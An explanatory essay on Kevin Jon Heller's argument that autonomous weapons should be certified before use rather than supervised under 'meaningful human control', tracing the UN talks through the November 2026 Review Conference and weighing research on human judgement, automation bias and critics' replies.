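# Kevin Jon Heller on "meaningful human control" and the autonomous weapons treaty debate

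## Meaningful human control in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Many states and campaign groups want a treaty on autonomous weapons to require meaningful human control (MHC), which means that people must keep real, informed control over the use of force. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, thinks this is the wrong standard. He argues that soldiers judge badly in combat and people supervise machines badly, so armed forces should certify a weapon before they use it instead of relying on someone to supervise it.

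An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The Israeli-made Harpy is an old and fairly simple example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects the signal of an air-defence radar, then dives onto the radar and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the specific radar or looks at what is next to it. An ordinary armed drone differs because a remote pilot chooses each target.

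That gap between activating a weapon and knowing what it will hit troubles the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes such weapons as already in use and spreading fast. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, were more guarded, saying that armed drones have struck targets on their own in some conflicts but that nobody has yet fielded such drones widely.

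### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. Two of its rules come up throughout the debate. One, distinction, means that an attacker may aim only at military targets, such as enemy fighters, bases and weapons, and never at civilians or their homes. This simple rule can be hard to apply. In a village, an attacker may have to tell a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle, or notice that a soldier is trying to surrender.

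Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. A sniper on the roof of a crowded apartment block is a lawful target, but flattening the block to kill the sniper would almost certainly break the rule. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and lawyers assess the decision on what the attacker could reasonably have foreseen, whatever happened afterwards.

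Both rules bind all states and cover every kind of weapon. Even the states most hostile to a treaty accept that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The dispute at the UN is over whether IHL should be supplemented, and in particular whether new law should require a person to make some of the judgments.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, a duty known as weapons review. In an April 2013 policy paper criticizing the British government's position, the group demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. Some accounts date the phrase later, to 2014, when governments first met to discuss autonomous weapons.

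Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to exclude purely formal control. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a screen lights up, without knowing why it lit up, takes part in the decision but controls nothing. Article 36 otherwise left "meaningful human control" vague on purpose. It wanted governments to debate how much control is enough, and a phrase that nobody could easily oppose was a good way to start that debate.

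The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots, told governments in 2014 that meaningful control had three minimum conditions. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area, including any changes since the attack was planned. That person must take an active part in the decision and have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm to bystanders. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. A Harpy crew would fail to meet at least the first two conditions.

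Heller takes these conditions as typical of what supporters of MHC want. They are the clearest statement of it, but also among the more demanding. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes asked for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability. A military could do much of this before an attack begins. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had warned in a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security that a strict reading would rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades without much protest. States never agreed on a definition, so critics of the standard have to choose a version of it, and an objection that defeats ICRAC's version may be much weaker against a looser one.

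The United States avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise well before a weapon is launched and without controlling it manually. The UN experts' draft text combined the two wordings as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CAHJC), but the older term remained in use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a disarmament group's account of consultations in early 2026, records one delegation's request for a prohibition on systems that do not allow for "meaningful human control or CAHJC". The ICRC also kept the older term, urging states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

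### The Convention and its expert group

These arguments have mostly taken place inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The CCW contains few rules of its own and works through protocols, each of which deals with one kind of weapon. Magnus Løvold reports on the talks for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that there are five protocols so far, including ones on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The members adopted the fifth in 2003.

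The states in the CCW talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover. The rule's one real advantage is that it keeps those four states in the talks.

Informal meetings began in 2014. Two years later, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The most important step for the present talks came in 2023, when the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This left open whether the elements would go into a binding treaty or voluntary guidelines.

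The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, did this through a rolling text, a draft he first put forward in the second session of 2024 and revised as states commented. The group met formally for thirty days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to states the following week, at a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of that meeting, the agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that IHL applies, require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and cover risk reduction and accountability. In den Bosch called this a "monumental result".

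Austria's delegate, however, told the same meeting that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Løvold says the United States and Russia pushed to delete or weaken provisions that had wide support. Løvold is partisan on this issue, but Austria's complaint is consistent with that account.

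### Who wants a binding treaty

States put off the question of legal form when they agreed on the group's 2023 mandate. By the autumn of 2026 they could hardly put it off any longer, because the mandate was about to expire and the Review Conference in November had to replace it.

Russia opposed new rules most openly. Its delegate told the September meeting that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that IHL exists to limit. The delegate also called human control an important element in complying with the law but said each state should decide what form it takes, so a government can endorse human control in principle and still reject any shared rule about it.

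The United States wanted much the same result. It and Russia have preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations and voluntary guidelines to a protocol, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Britain has long held that existing IHL is enough. In September its delegate welcomed the report warmly and asked for a follow-up that could "command broad support", without mentioning a new treaty. France and Germany have taken positions in between. In 2017 they jointly proposed a legally non-binding political declaration, and in 2022 they joined five other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate wholly outside human control and to regulate the rest. China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

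On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee at the Review Conference, then proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. The ICRC also wanted a new protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that states now had a text they could start negotiating from. It asked for a one-year deadline and told states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol.

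Supporters of a treaty often cite numbers that vary widely because they measure different things. Two of the numbers below come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Another comes from Stop Killer Robots' own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

| States | What the count measures | Source |
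|---|---|---|
| 130 | General support for a legally binding instrument, expressed at any time since the monitoring began | Automated Decision Research |
| 76 | Support for negotiating on the basis of the GGE's text; 70 of these states belong to the CCW | Automated Decision Research |
| 163 | Votes on 29 October 2026, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
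| 98 | Support for a legally binding instrument as of the midpoint of the November 2026 Review Conference | Stop Killer Robots |

The 163 states, the largest group, made the mildest request, voting for negotiations on an instrument that need not be binding. The vote was open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. The group of 76 is smaller, but its support is more significant because these governments were ready to work from an actual draft. Some of them, though, had not explicitly backed a binding treaty. The 76 had also endorsed versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the cuts that Austria complained of.

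Support for a legal instrument was lower among the countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 most frequent speakers, 13 favoured an instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to it in the closed meetings. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and few delegates seemed to know what that was. It was followed by an instrument with "binding and non-binding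 elements". At about two in the morning the draft on the screen still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Both had been removed by half past three. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is close to the full title of the CCW, which is a convention on "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on the use of certain weapons.

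The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, which gives the expert process two more years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the agreement leaves open whether the result will be binding. The agreement also does not settle what the instrument would require of the people who use these weapons.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the deal a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair. The members have agreed for the first time to work on an instrument itself, not just elements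 of one, and they have set a date. But the same consensus rule will govern the outcome in 2028, so either Russia or the United States can still block a protocol.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, and some former military officials have said that states should be ready to consider another forum. Governments that had lost patience with the CCW went outside it to negotiate the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and they got strong texts fairly quickly. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

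## What experiments and accidents show about human judgement and supervision

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts accordingly. He thinks no such soldier exists, and cites dozens of psychological studies as evidence.

### Judgement under pressure

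A 1993 experiment by Bruce Perrin, Barbara Barnett and Larry Walrath is one of the studies closest to real military work. They tested trained tactical action officers, who serve on warships and help decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. The officers worked through six simulated 18-minute scenarios. They could consult radar emissions, intercepted conversations, airline routes and timetables, the aircraft's response to radio warnings, and its changes in height and speed. The researchers varied this information between scenarios to expose different biases.

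The officers tended to neglect the base rate, which is how common hostile aircraft are. On a busy airline route, for example, an ambiguous blip is probably an airliner. They also paid too little attention to how reliable each source was. The order in which evidence arrived had a particularly strong effect. They gave more weight to information that fitted their conclusion, and remembered more of it. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

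That is good evidence that ordinary naval training and experience don't remove these biases. But Heller gives no figure for how often the officers misjudged the threat, and we would need one to compare them with a machine.

Some of the other studies Heller cites give figures. Rolf Larsen (2001) found that 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) had police officers decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. When the officers were anxious, their share of wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20%. These numbers are alarming, but they come from staged tests that the researchers designed to be difficult.

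Heller finds little support in the research on debiasing for Noel Sharkey's hope that better training will improve people's judgement. Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has proposed spending money on training instead of on technological "hopeware". Teaching people about biases, urging them to take care and giving them feedback have had little reliable effect. Training in statistics helps with simple tasks, and people do somewhat better if they know they will have to account for a decision. A US Army review considered techniques such as arguing against the decision one is about to make, and concluded that soldiers in combat often lack the time to use them.

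Heller goes too far, though, when he concludes that there is no evident way to reduce the relevant biases substantially. He accepts that changing the setting in which people choose can limit the effect of emotion, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food first, but he dismisses this remedy because soldiers cannot choose what they meet in combat. Armed forces do, however, choose the screens, alarms and crew routines. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy began a six-year research programme on human performance and the design of combat systems, according to Arcadia Cognerati's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston*, an interview with a Navy research psychologist. Schipani's *The Interaction of Decision Aid Usage, Training Methodology, and Personality Construct* (2003), an Army Research Laboratory report, studied decision aids and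 training methods in the decision making of two-person air crews. Such work can be useful without removing the biases, because a biased supervisor can still catch some of a machine's mistakes.

### Mistaken targets in real wars

Heller cites two estimates from real wars of how much civilian harm resulted from misidentification, meaning attacks on civilians mistaken for lawful targets. Larry Lewis attributed about 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification, while Gregory McNeal attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to it. The estimates cover different wars and different harms, since "casualties" normally includes the wounded.

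Both estimates are shares of the harm done, not error rates. Suppose an army identified ten thousand targets correctly and two wrongly, and those two mistakes caused all the civilian deaths. Misidentification would account for 100% of those deaths even though the army was almost always right. The estimates also don't show what a machine would have done with the same intelligence, which may itself have been wrong.

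Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), describe one such mistake in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw people cutting grass in an area where there had been attacks. They took the sickles for guns and assumed the people were men because they saw no headscarves. In fact the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

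Friendly fire may be better evidence than either percentage, because soldiers have strong reasons to avoid it. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that the United States lost.

### Three problems with supervising machines

A person at a console avoids much of the noise, heat and exhaustion of close combat, but Heller thinks nearly all the cognitive limits still apply and that working with a machine adds more.

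Heller begins with automation complacency, or overtrust: accepting a machine's output without checking it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review found it in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Instructions to verify the output did not prevent it. Complacency also tends to grow as the machine improves, because a long run of correct answers gives the operator less reason to check. Some of this is sensible, since nobody can check everything and a reliable machine needs less checking, but it is dangerous when a rare mistake can kill someone.

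The opposite failing is undertrust, where an operator ignores or overrides a machine that is right. Heller points out that reminding people that a machine is fallible can cause undertrust, so a remedy for complacency may replace one failing with the other.

Attention is also a problem for operators. Constantly watching the screens overloads them, but if they relax until the weapon selects a target, they must go from near-idleness to a hard decision within moments, and people make many errors when they do that.

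Heller expects faster weapons to make these problems worse, because combat between machines may leave no time for a person to understand a proposed attack, let alone judge it. A swarm consists of many small munitions that share information about targets and coordinate their strikes after launch, and Heller calls controlling its target selection "cognitively impossible". He adds that complacency typically appears when several tasks compete for an operator's attention, as they would with a swarm.

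This is a convincing objection to requiring a person to approve every target. ICRAC's conditions come close to requiring that, since they include full awareness and time to deliberate. The objection is much weaker against looser versions of meaningful human control, because a commander can limit where a swarm flies and for how long without following each munition.

### Vincennes and McCain

Heller illustrates undertrust with two naval accidents. In 1988 (his article misprints the year as 1998 here), the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly indicated that the plane was climbing, but the operators ignored this and believed the plane was descending. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a Liberian tanker. Heller attributes the collision to the captain's distrust of a new navigation system,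 which had been "glitchy".

Neither is a strong example. Earlier in the same article, Heller uses the Vincennes to illustrate confirmation bias. In his account, the captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile and disregarded the alternative, though it had occurred to the crew more than once. Johnston's account also emphasises stress, narrowed attention and the search for confirming evidence. If this explanation is right, the crew overlooked the altitude because it didn't fit what they expected, and may not have distrusted the computer at all. Expectation and distrust may both have played a part, but a navy would respond to them differently. A clearer display of altitude might help a crew misled by its expectations, but would do little for a crew that thought the display was wrong.

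The McCain's captain distrusted a system that kept malfunctioning, which is not obviously irrational. Undertrust means rejecting a machine that is right, and Heller doesn't show that this one was right. The case also bears only indirectly on weapons, because the machine was a navigation system. Heller's account of undertrust in the two accidents relies on a policy report, a naval magazine article and an essay by the law scholar Rebecca Crootof, and he cites no official investigation of either ship.

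The 2021 American drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, gives Heller firmer support. The Air Force general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias. The military expected an Islamic State suicide attack from a car of that make and model at that location, and the drone operators disregarded signs that they had the wrong car. But this too is a case of people misjudging a target, with no autonomous weapon for them to overrule. The accidents Heller cites support his claims about judgement much better than his claims about undertrust.

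### When a supervisor reduces errors

That weakness matters for the conclusion Heller reached two years later. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 reply to his critics, he wrote that people belong in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons and out of it if we can.

A simple calculation helps to test this. It is not Heller's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the machine makes the wrong decision at rate p. A supervisor catches a share c of those errors but also spoils a share o of the machine's correct decisions. The supervisor prevents pc errors and adds (1 − p)o, so supervision reduces the total only if

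pc > (1 − p)o.

Suppose a human supervisor catches 30% of a machine's errors but turns 2% of its correct decisions into errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions. The supervisor corrects 300 and adds 180, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.8%. If the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, it makes 200 errors. The supervisor corrects 60 and adds 196, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.36%. With these numbers, supervision raises the error rate whenever the machine alone is wrong less than 6.25% of the time.

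Heller is right that a sufficiently good machine can perform better without a supervisor, but how good it must be also depends on the supervisor. A supervisor who corrects 90% of errors and reverses only one correct decision in a thousand would still improve the results of a machine that was wrong 1% of the time.

The calculation also separates complacency from undertrust. A completely complacent supervisor approves everything, so c and o are both zero and the error rate does not change, though the supervisor's presence may give commanders false confidence. Supervisors add errors only by wrongly overriding the machine, which is undertrust. Heller's case for taking people out of the loop therefore requires evidence about undertrust, but most of the research he cites on supervision concerns complacency.

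The kind of override matters too. A supervisor who can only abort attacks can overturn a correct decision only by stopping a lawful strike. That may do serious military harm and endanger soldiers or civilians whom the strike would have protected, but it does not directly add an unlawful attack. In the example with the better machine, unlawful strikes would fall from 2% to 1.4% of all proposed strikes, and the army would lose about 2% of its lawful ones. If the aim is to comply with the law of war, as Heller frames it, this is a worthwhile trade-off, at least when there is time for supervision. The crew of the Vincennes could shoot down the airliner because they had the power to start an attack, which a supervisor who could only abort one would not have had.

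### The dispute over accuracy figures

Applying the inequality requires a believable error rate for the machine. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, scholars of the ethics of war and members of ICRAC, examined Heller's figures in a 2024 reply. Heller had cited 94.78% accuracy for a system made by the Chinese company Malong Technologies, a figure that came from company material about sorting photographs of consumer goods. He had also cited "nearly 95%" certainty in recognising certain types of weapon for PatScan, a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. That figure came from a promotional video.

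Those are poor grounds for predicting how a weapon will perform in battle. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and newer systems would probably do better on the same tasks. But Schwarz and Renic mainly object that bad weather, poor images, camouflage and an enemy who tries to fool the sensors can all defeat a system that performs well in a controlled test. Developers also have little suitable data on violent behaviour to train it with.

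Heller accepts much of this. He agrees that states should be sceptical of vendors and must not leave weapons reviews to them. He replies that soldiers also go into situations for which nobody trained them, and that machines can practise more often because they don't need food or sleep. An army also cannot safely give its soldiers a realistic fear of death in training, but a machine feels no fear, so its training doesn't have to reproduce it. The point about fear is a good one, but the extra practice is worth much less if the simulations differ from the battlefield, as Schwarz and Renic suspect they do.

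Heller also became more guarded. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons would obey the law of war better than soldiers. In 2025 he called this a prediction that could be wrong.

Statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, and military secrecy makes them hard to obtain. In another 2024 reply, Marta Bo asked how anyone can compare machine errors with human errors without them. She added that there is no agreement on how many errors would make a weapon unacceptable, and that in medicine people tolerate errors by AI less than errors by humans.

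Heller answers that psychologists have learned a good deal even though they can't reproduce combat exactly, since they "are not permitted to kill their test subjects", and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. In one US Army simulation, a quarter of about 2,000 soldiers failed to reach the lowest qualifying standard, 23 hits out of 40. Marksmanship scores don't measure whether a soldier has chosen the right person to shoot, though bad aim also kills bystanders. Bo's argument is stronger here, but the missing data equally weakens any claim that soldiers are more reliable than machines.

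### Lavender and human-machine teams

Bo's larger objection is that "human or machine?" is often the wrong question, because many armed forces intend to use people and AI together. Her main examples are Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli decision-support systems that process intelligence and propose targets. People then authorise the attacks, so neither system is itself an autonomous weapon. Bo quotes a report by the magazine +972 in which one source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. The source described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

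Schwarz and Renic give a similar example from Project Maven, an American targeting programme, in which a person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

Heller agrees that Lavender is a cause for concern but argues that automation bias does damage only when the machine's recommendations are wrong. A system that helps soldiers identify targets more accurately reduces civilian harm, and whether a given system does so is an empirical question.

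These examples come from Heller's critics, but they fit his low opinion of supervision rather well. They also fit the opposing view, since supporters of meaningful human control would say that a 20-second check is the empty formality they meant to exclude. To tell which view is right, researchers would have to give reviewers different amounts of time and information for the same recommendations, then count the wrong recommendations they caught and the correct ones they rejected. If reviewers did hardly better with ten minutes than with 20 seconds, Heller's position would be much stronger.

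### The six-step comparison

In 2022, Trabucco and Heller proposed a way to fill part of this gap. For each rule of the law of war, researchers would break compliance into specific mental tasks and compare machines with soldiers on each one. One of their examples is a civilian truck that is loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces are operating, but is not a lawful target.

| Step | Applied to the truck |
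|---|---|
| List the tasks needed to obey the rule | Recognise a vehicle; see that it is a truck and not a tank; see that it is civilian; work out that it carries supplies for civilian building and not, say, ammunition |
| Assess machines now | Excellent sensors, but trouble recognising objects in many combat settings, especially dense cities |
| Project how machines will improve | Object recognition has improved quickly; judgement lags behind |
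| Assess soldiers now | Stress, heat, lack of sleep, competing tasks and the expectation of seeing an enemy could all make the truck look military |
| Ask whether soldiers can improve | Known methods rely on careful reasoning, for which combat often leaves no time |
| Map where each does better | Left open until someone does the research |

The first three tasks mostly involve recognising objects, and machines have a good chance of outperforming people at that. The last is harder because bags of cement look the same whether they are going to a school or a bunker. Even a perfect camera would not show where they were going, and a soldier looking at the truck might not know either.

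Trabucco and Heller called their analysis "impressionistic" and concluded only that autonomous weapons would probably do better in some situations eventually. In his 2025 reply, Heller still wrote that "we must" make the comparison, and cited the 2022 article for how to do it. The method also compares a machine alone with a soldier alone, so to answer Bo, researchers would have to test the two working together.

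## Heller's case for certifying weapons before use, and the replies

Heller wants people to stay involved in the use of force, but to do their work before anyone launches the weapon, when they have time to think.

### Why the timing matters

Heller's 2023 argument starts from the claim that someone who supervises a weapon in real time judges little better than a soldier in the fight. He then raises the objection that people also program and activate autonomous weapons, and asks why their judgement would be any better.

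Heller replies that programmers and commanders can decide more carefully because they do so before combat. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive, largely unconscious thinking (Type 1) from slow, deliberate, rule-based thinking (Type 2), which is less prone to bias. Combat pushes people into Type 1. In what Heller calls "the cooler moments before combat begins", a programmer or commander can compare options, argue with colleagues and ask for more information. They are probably less tired and angry, and they don't have to watch several screens at once. They may still trust a machine too much, but they have time to check how it performed on earlier missions. Swarms are also less of a problem for them, because they finish their part before the munitions start choosing targets.

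This argument works well for programmers and for attacks planned days ahead, but less well for the people who activate the weapon, whom Heller treats the same way. A crew launching under shellfire at tanks it heard about two minutes ago is not deciding calmly.

### Cummings's two layers

Heller takes the idea of "meaningful human certification" from M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, who proposed it in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for *Technology and Society*. She divides target identification into two layers, strategic and design. In the strategic layer, a decision-maker, usually a senior one, certifies that a target is lawful, and under what conditions. Distinction and proportionality both apply here. The design layer concerns whether the weapon can identify and engage that target "with better than human odds" and whether it can adapt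 if conditions change.

The Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for buildings and bridges. It can strike within metres of a mapped target from more than 1,000 miles away, while a pilot on the same mission may be tired, overloaded and under fire. Moving targets are much harder. In 2019 Cummings thought computer vision was far too unreliable for them, citing software that misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine seen in unusual positions. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but she also warned that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors, and better scores on familiar images don't solve that problem.

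Heller adopts both layers but asks only that the weapon do at least as well as people, whereas Cummings wants it to do better, and significantly better against moving targets.

One of Cummings's own cases shows how the strategic layer can fail. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the mistake. The attack was planned and the target was fixed, which are the conditions in which Heller expects people to reason well. Early decisions may still be better on average, but their mistakes can spread further. An error in a certified target profile affects every munition that uses it, while a pilot who misreads a shape on the ground may destroy one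 wrong vehicle.

### One mission under both standards

A hypothetical mission shows what each of the two standards covers. An enemy tank company is about to cross ten kilometres of farmland. A commander wants to send a loitering munition similar to the Harpy, but with a camera for detecting tanks. It can fly for 40 minutes. Its software follows a rule of the kind Heller quotes, attacking if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95% and otherwise continuing to search.

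| Moment | Under ICRAC's conditions | Under certification |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Lawyers review whether the munition is lawful | Lawyers do the same review; testers also compare the munition with soldiers at recognising tanks, and approve it for open country in daylight but not for towns |
| The evening before | The commander chooses the area and briefs an operator | The commander and a legal adviser choose enemy tanks as the class of target, set the area and time, exclude two villages, estimate the harm to civilians and check that conditions match the tests |
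| After launch | The operator watches the area | Nobody has to watch |
| The camera finds a match | The operator checks that it is a tank, looks for civilians, weighs the expected harm and approves or refuses | The munition attacks; no person chooses this particular tank |
| Farm workers walk up to the tank | The operator can abort | The munition breaks off only if its designers gave it a way to detect people, and it works |

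Under ICRAC's conditions, an operator makes the last decision and may have only seconds to do so, over a video link that the enemy can jam. If weapons are certified before use instead, the commander makes that decision the evening before and has to predict what the munition will encounter.

### The comparative test

Heller's comparative test allows an army to use a weapon in a given situation only if the weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would there. A weapon must pass this test to be certified. His 2025 reply clarified that the test applies to each combat situation separately, so a weapon might pass at sea and fail in a city. Heller thinks that machines may outperform people fairly soon in air and naval combat, but that in close fighting in dense urban areas this could take decades or never happen. The reply also clarified that the burden of proof is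 on the state that wants to use the weapon. For example, if nobody knows whether a munition is as good as soldiers at finding tanks on farmland, the commander is not allowed to use it there.

This position is stricter than his reputation as a defender of "killer robots" might suggest. But under the same test, states can be required, not just allowed, to use autonomous weapons. Heller argues that if a state could reduce civilian casualties by using an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers, its existing legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require it to do so.

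The reply leaves open who would judge the state's proof, which matters a great deal if the evidence is secret. It also doesn't specify which soldiers the weapon should be compared with. A munition might perform better than exhausted infantry but worse than a rested drone pilot with a good camera. If the army could have sent the pilot, the pilot is surely the fairer comparison.

### When the battlefield changes after launch

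A certificate describes how a weapon performs in the conditions that people expected. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the munition recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes one in a thousand other vehicles for a tank. If the area contains ten tanks and 200 other vehicles, it will on average match 9.5 tanks and 0.2 other vehicles, so about one match in fifty is wrong. If a column of refugees then drives in and raises the number of other vehicles to 2,000, the munition will match two of them on average, and about one match in six will be wrong. The test results are still correct, but the commander's estimate of the error rate is now far too low. A soldier who is worse at recognising individual vehicles might still notice the refugees.

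Ordinary weapons have this problem too. In Heller's example, a soldier fires a rocket at an ammunition depot with few civilians nearby, and dozens more arrive while the rocket is in the air. But a rocket arrives within minutes, and the situation has much longer to change while a munition circles for 40 minutes. The law also requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but that duty does little good if nobody has a way of finding out.

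Certifiers can reduce the danger by approving only short flights over small areas, or by testing whether the weapon can detect changes. Cummings imagines a future missile that detects a child in the last seconds and diverts to a less harmful place. But nobody can test every possible change. Heller usually answers that nobody can train soldiers for everything either, but that doesn't explain why a commander with a working video link should leave it switched off. Certification is also compatible with having a supervisor who can only abort attacks.

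### A rival to control, or a form of it?

Cummings calls meaningful human control "illusory", but in the same article she says "the most meaningful form of human control" is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. By that description, certifying a weapon is a way of controlling it.

Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept of MHC, would agree with much of this. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that control means "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". She says nobody has ever had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether a slingshot or a nuclear missile. She argues that an imaginary combat aircraft that flies out, assesses threats, selects a munition, fires it and returns home could be entirely permissible under MHC. But she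 considers MHC broader than a legal review of the weapon, so passing one would not be enough.

Roff's earlier paper with Richard Moyes, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), sets a requirement that certification could fail to meet. Roff and Moyes call for control before, during and after the use of force. During it, they want a person to make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, that of the individual engagement. Orders from a distant headquarters are not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. A general who approved "enemy tanks" for a whole front and a whole month might satisfy Cummings's strategic layer, which is usually the work of senior people, but would fail Roff and Moyes's requirement.

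The tank mission would probably pass, because a local commander judges one flight over one area. But Roff and Moyes admit that the law doesn't define in practical terms how large an "attack" can be. They worry that armed forces will stretch the word until one judgement covers targets scattered over a huge area that the commander knows almost nothing about. Their disagreement with Heller is therefore about how much space and time a single human decision may cover, which is a narrower question than whether to choose control or certification. Heller gives no figure for the space or the time.

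### Dignity and moral judgement

Some critics would reject the tank mission even if the munition never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot treat the use of force with the gravity it deserves, and that a human should "decide afresh" each time. Others add that such a weapon treats the people it kills as data points and so denies them dignity.

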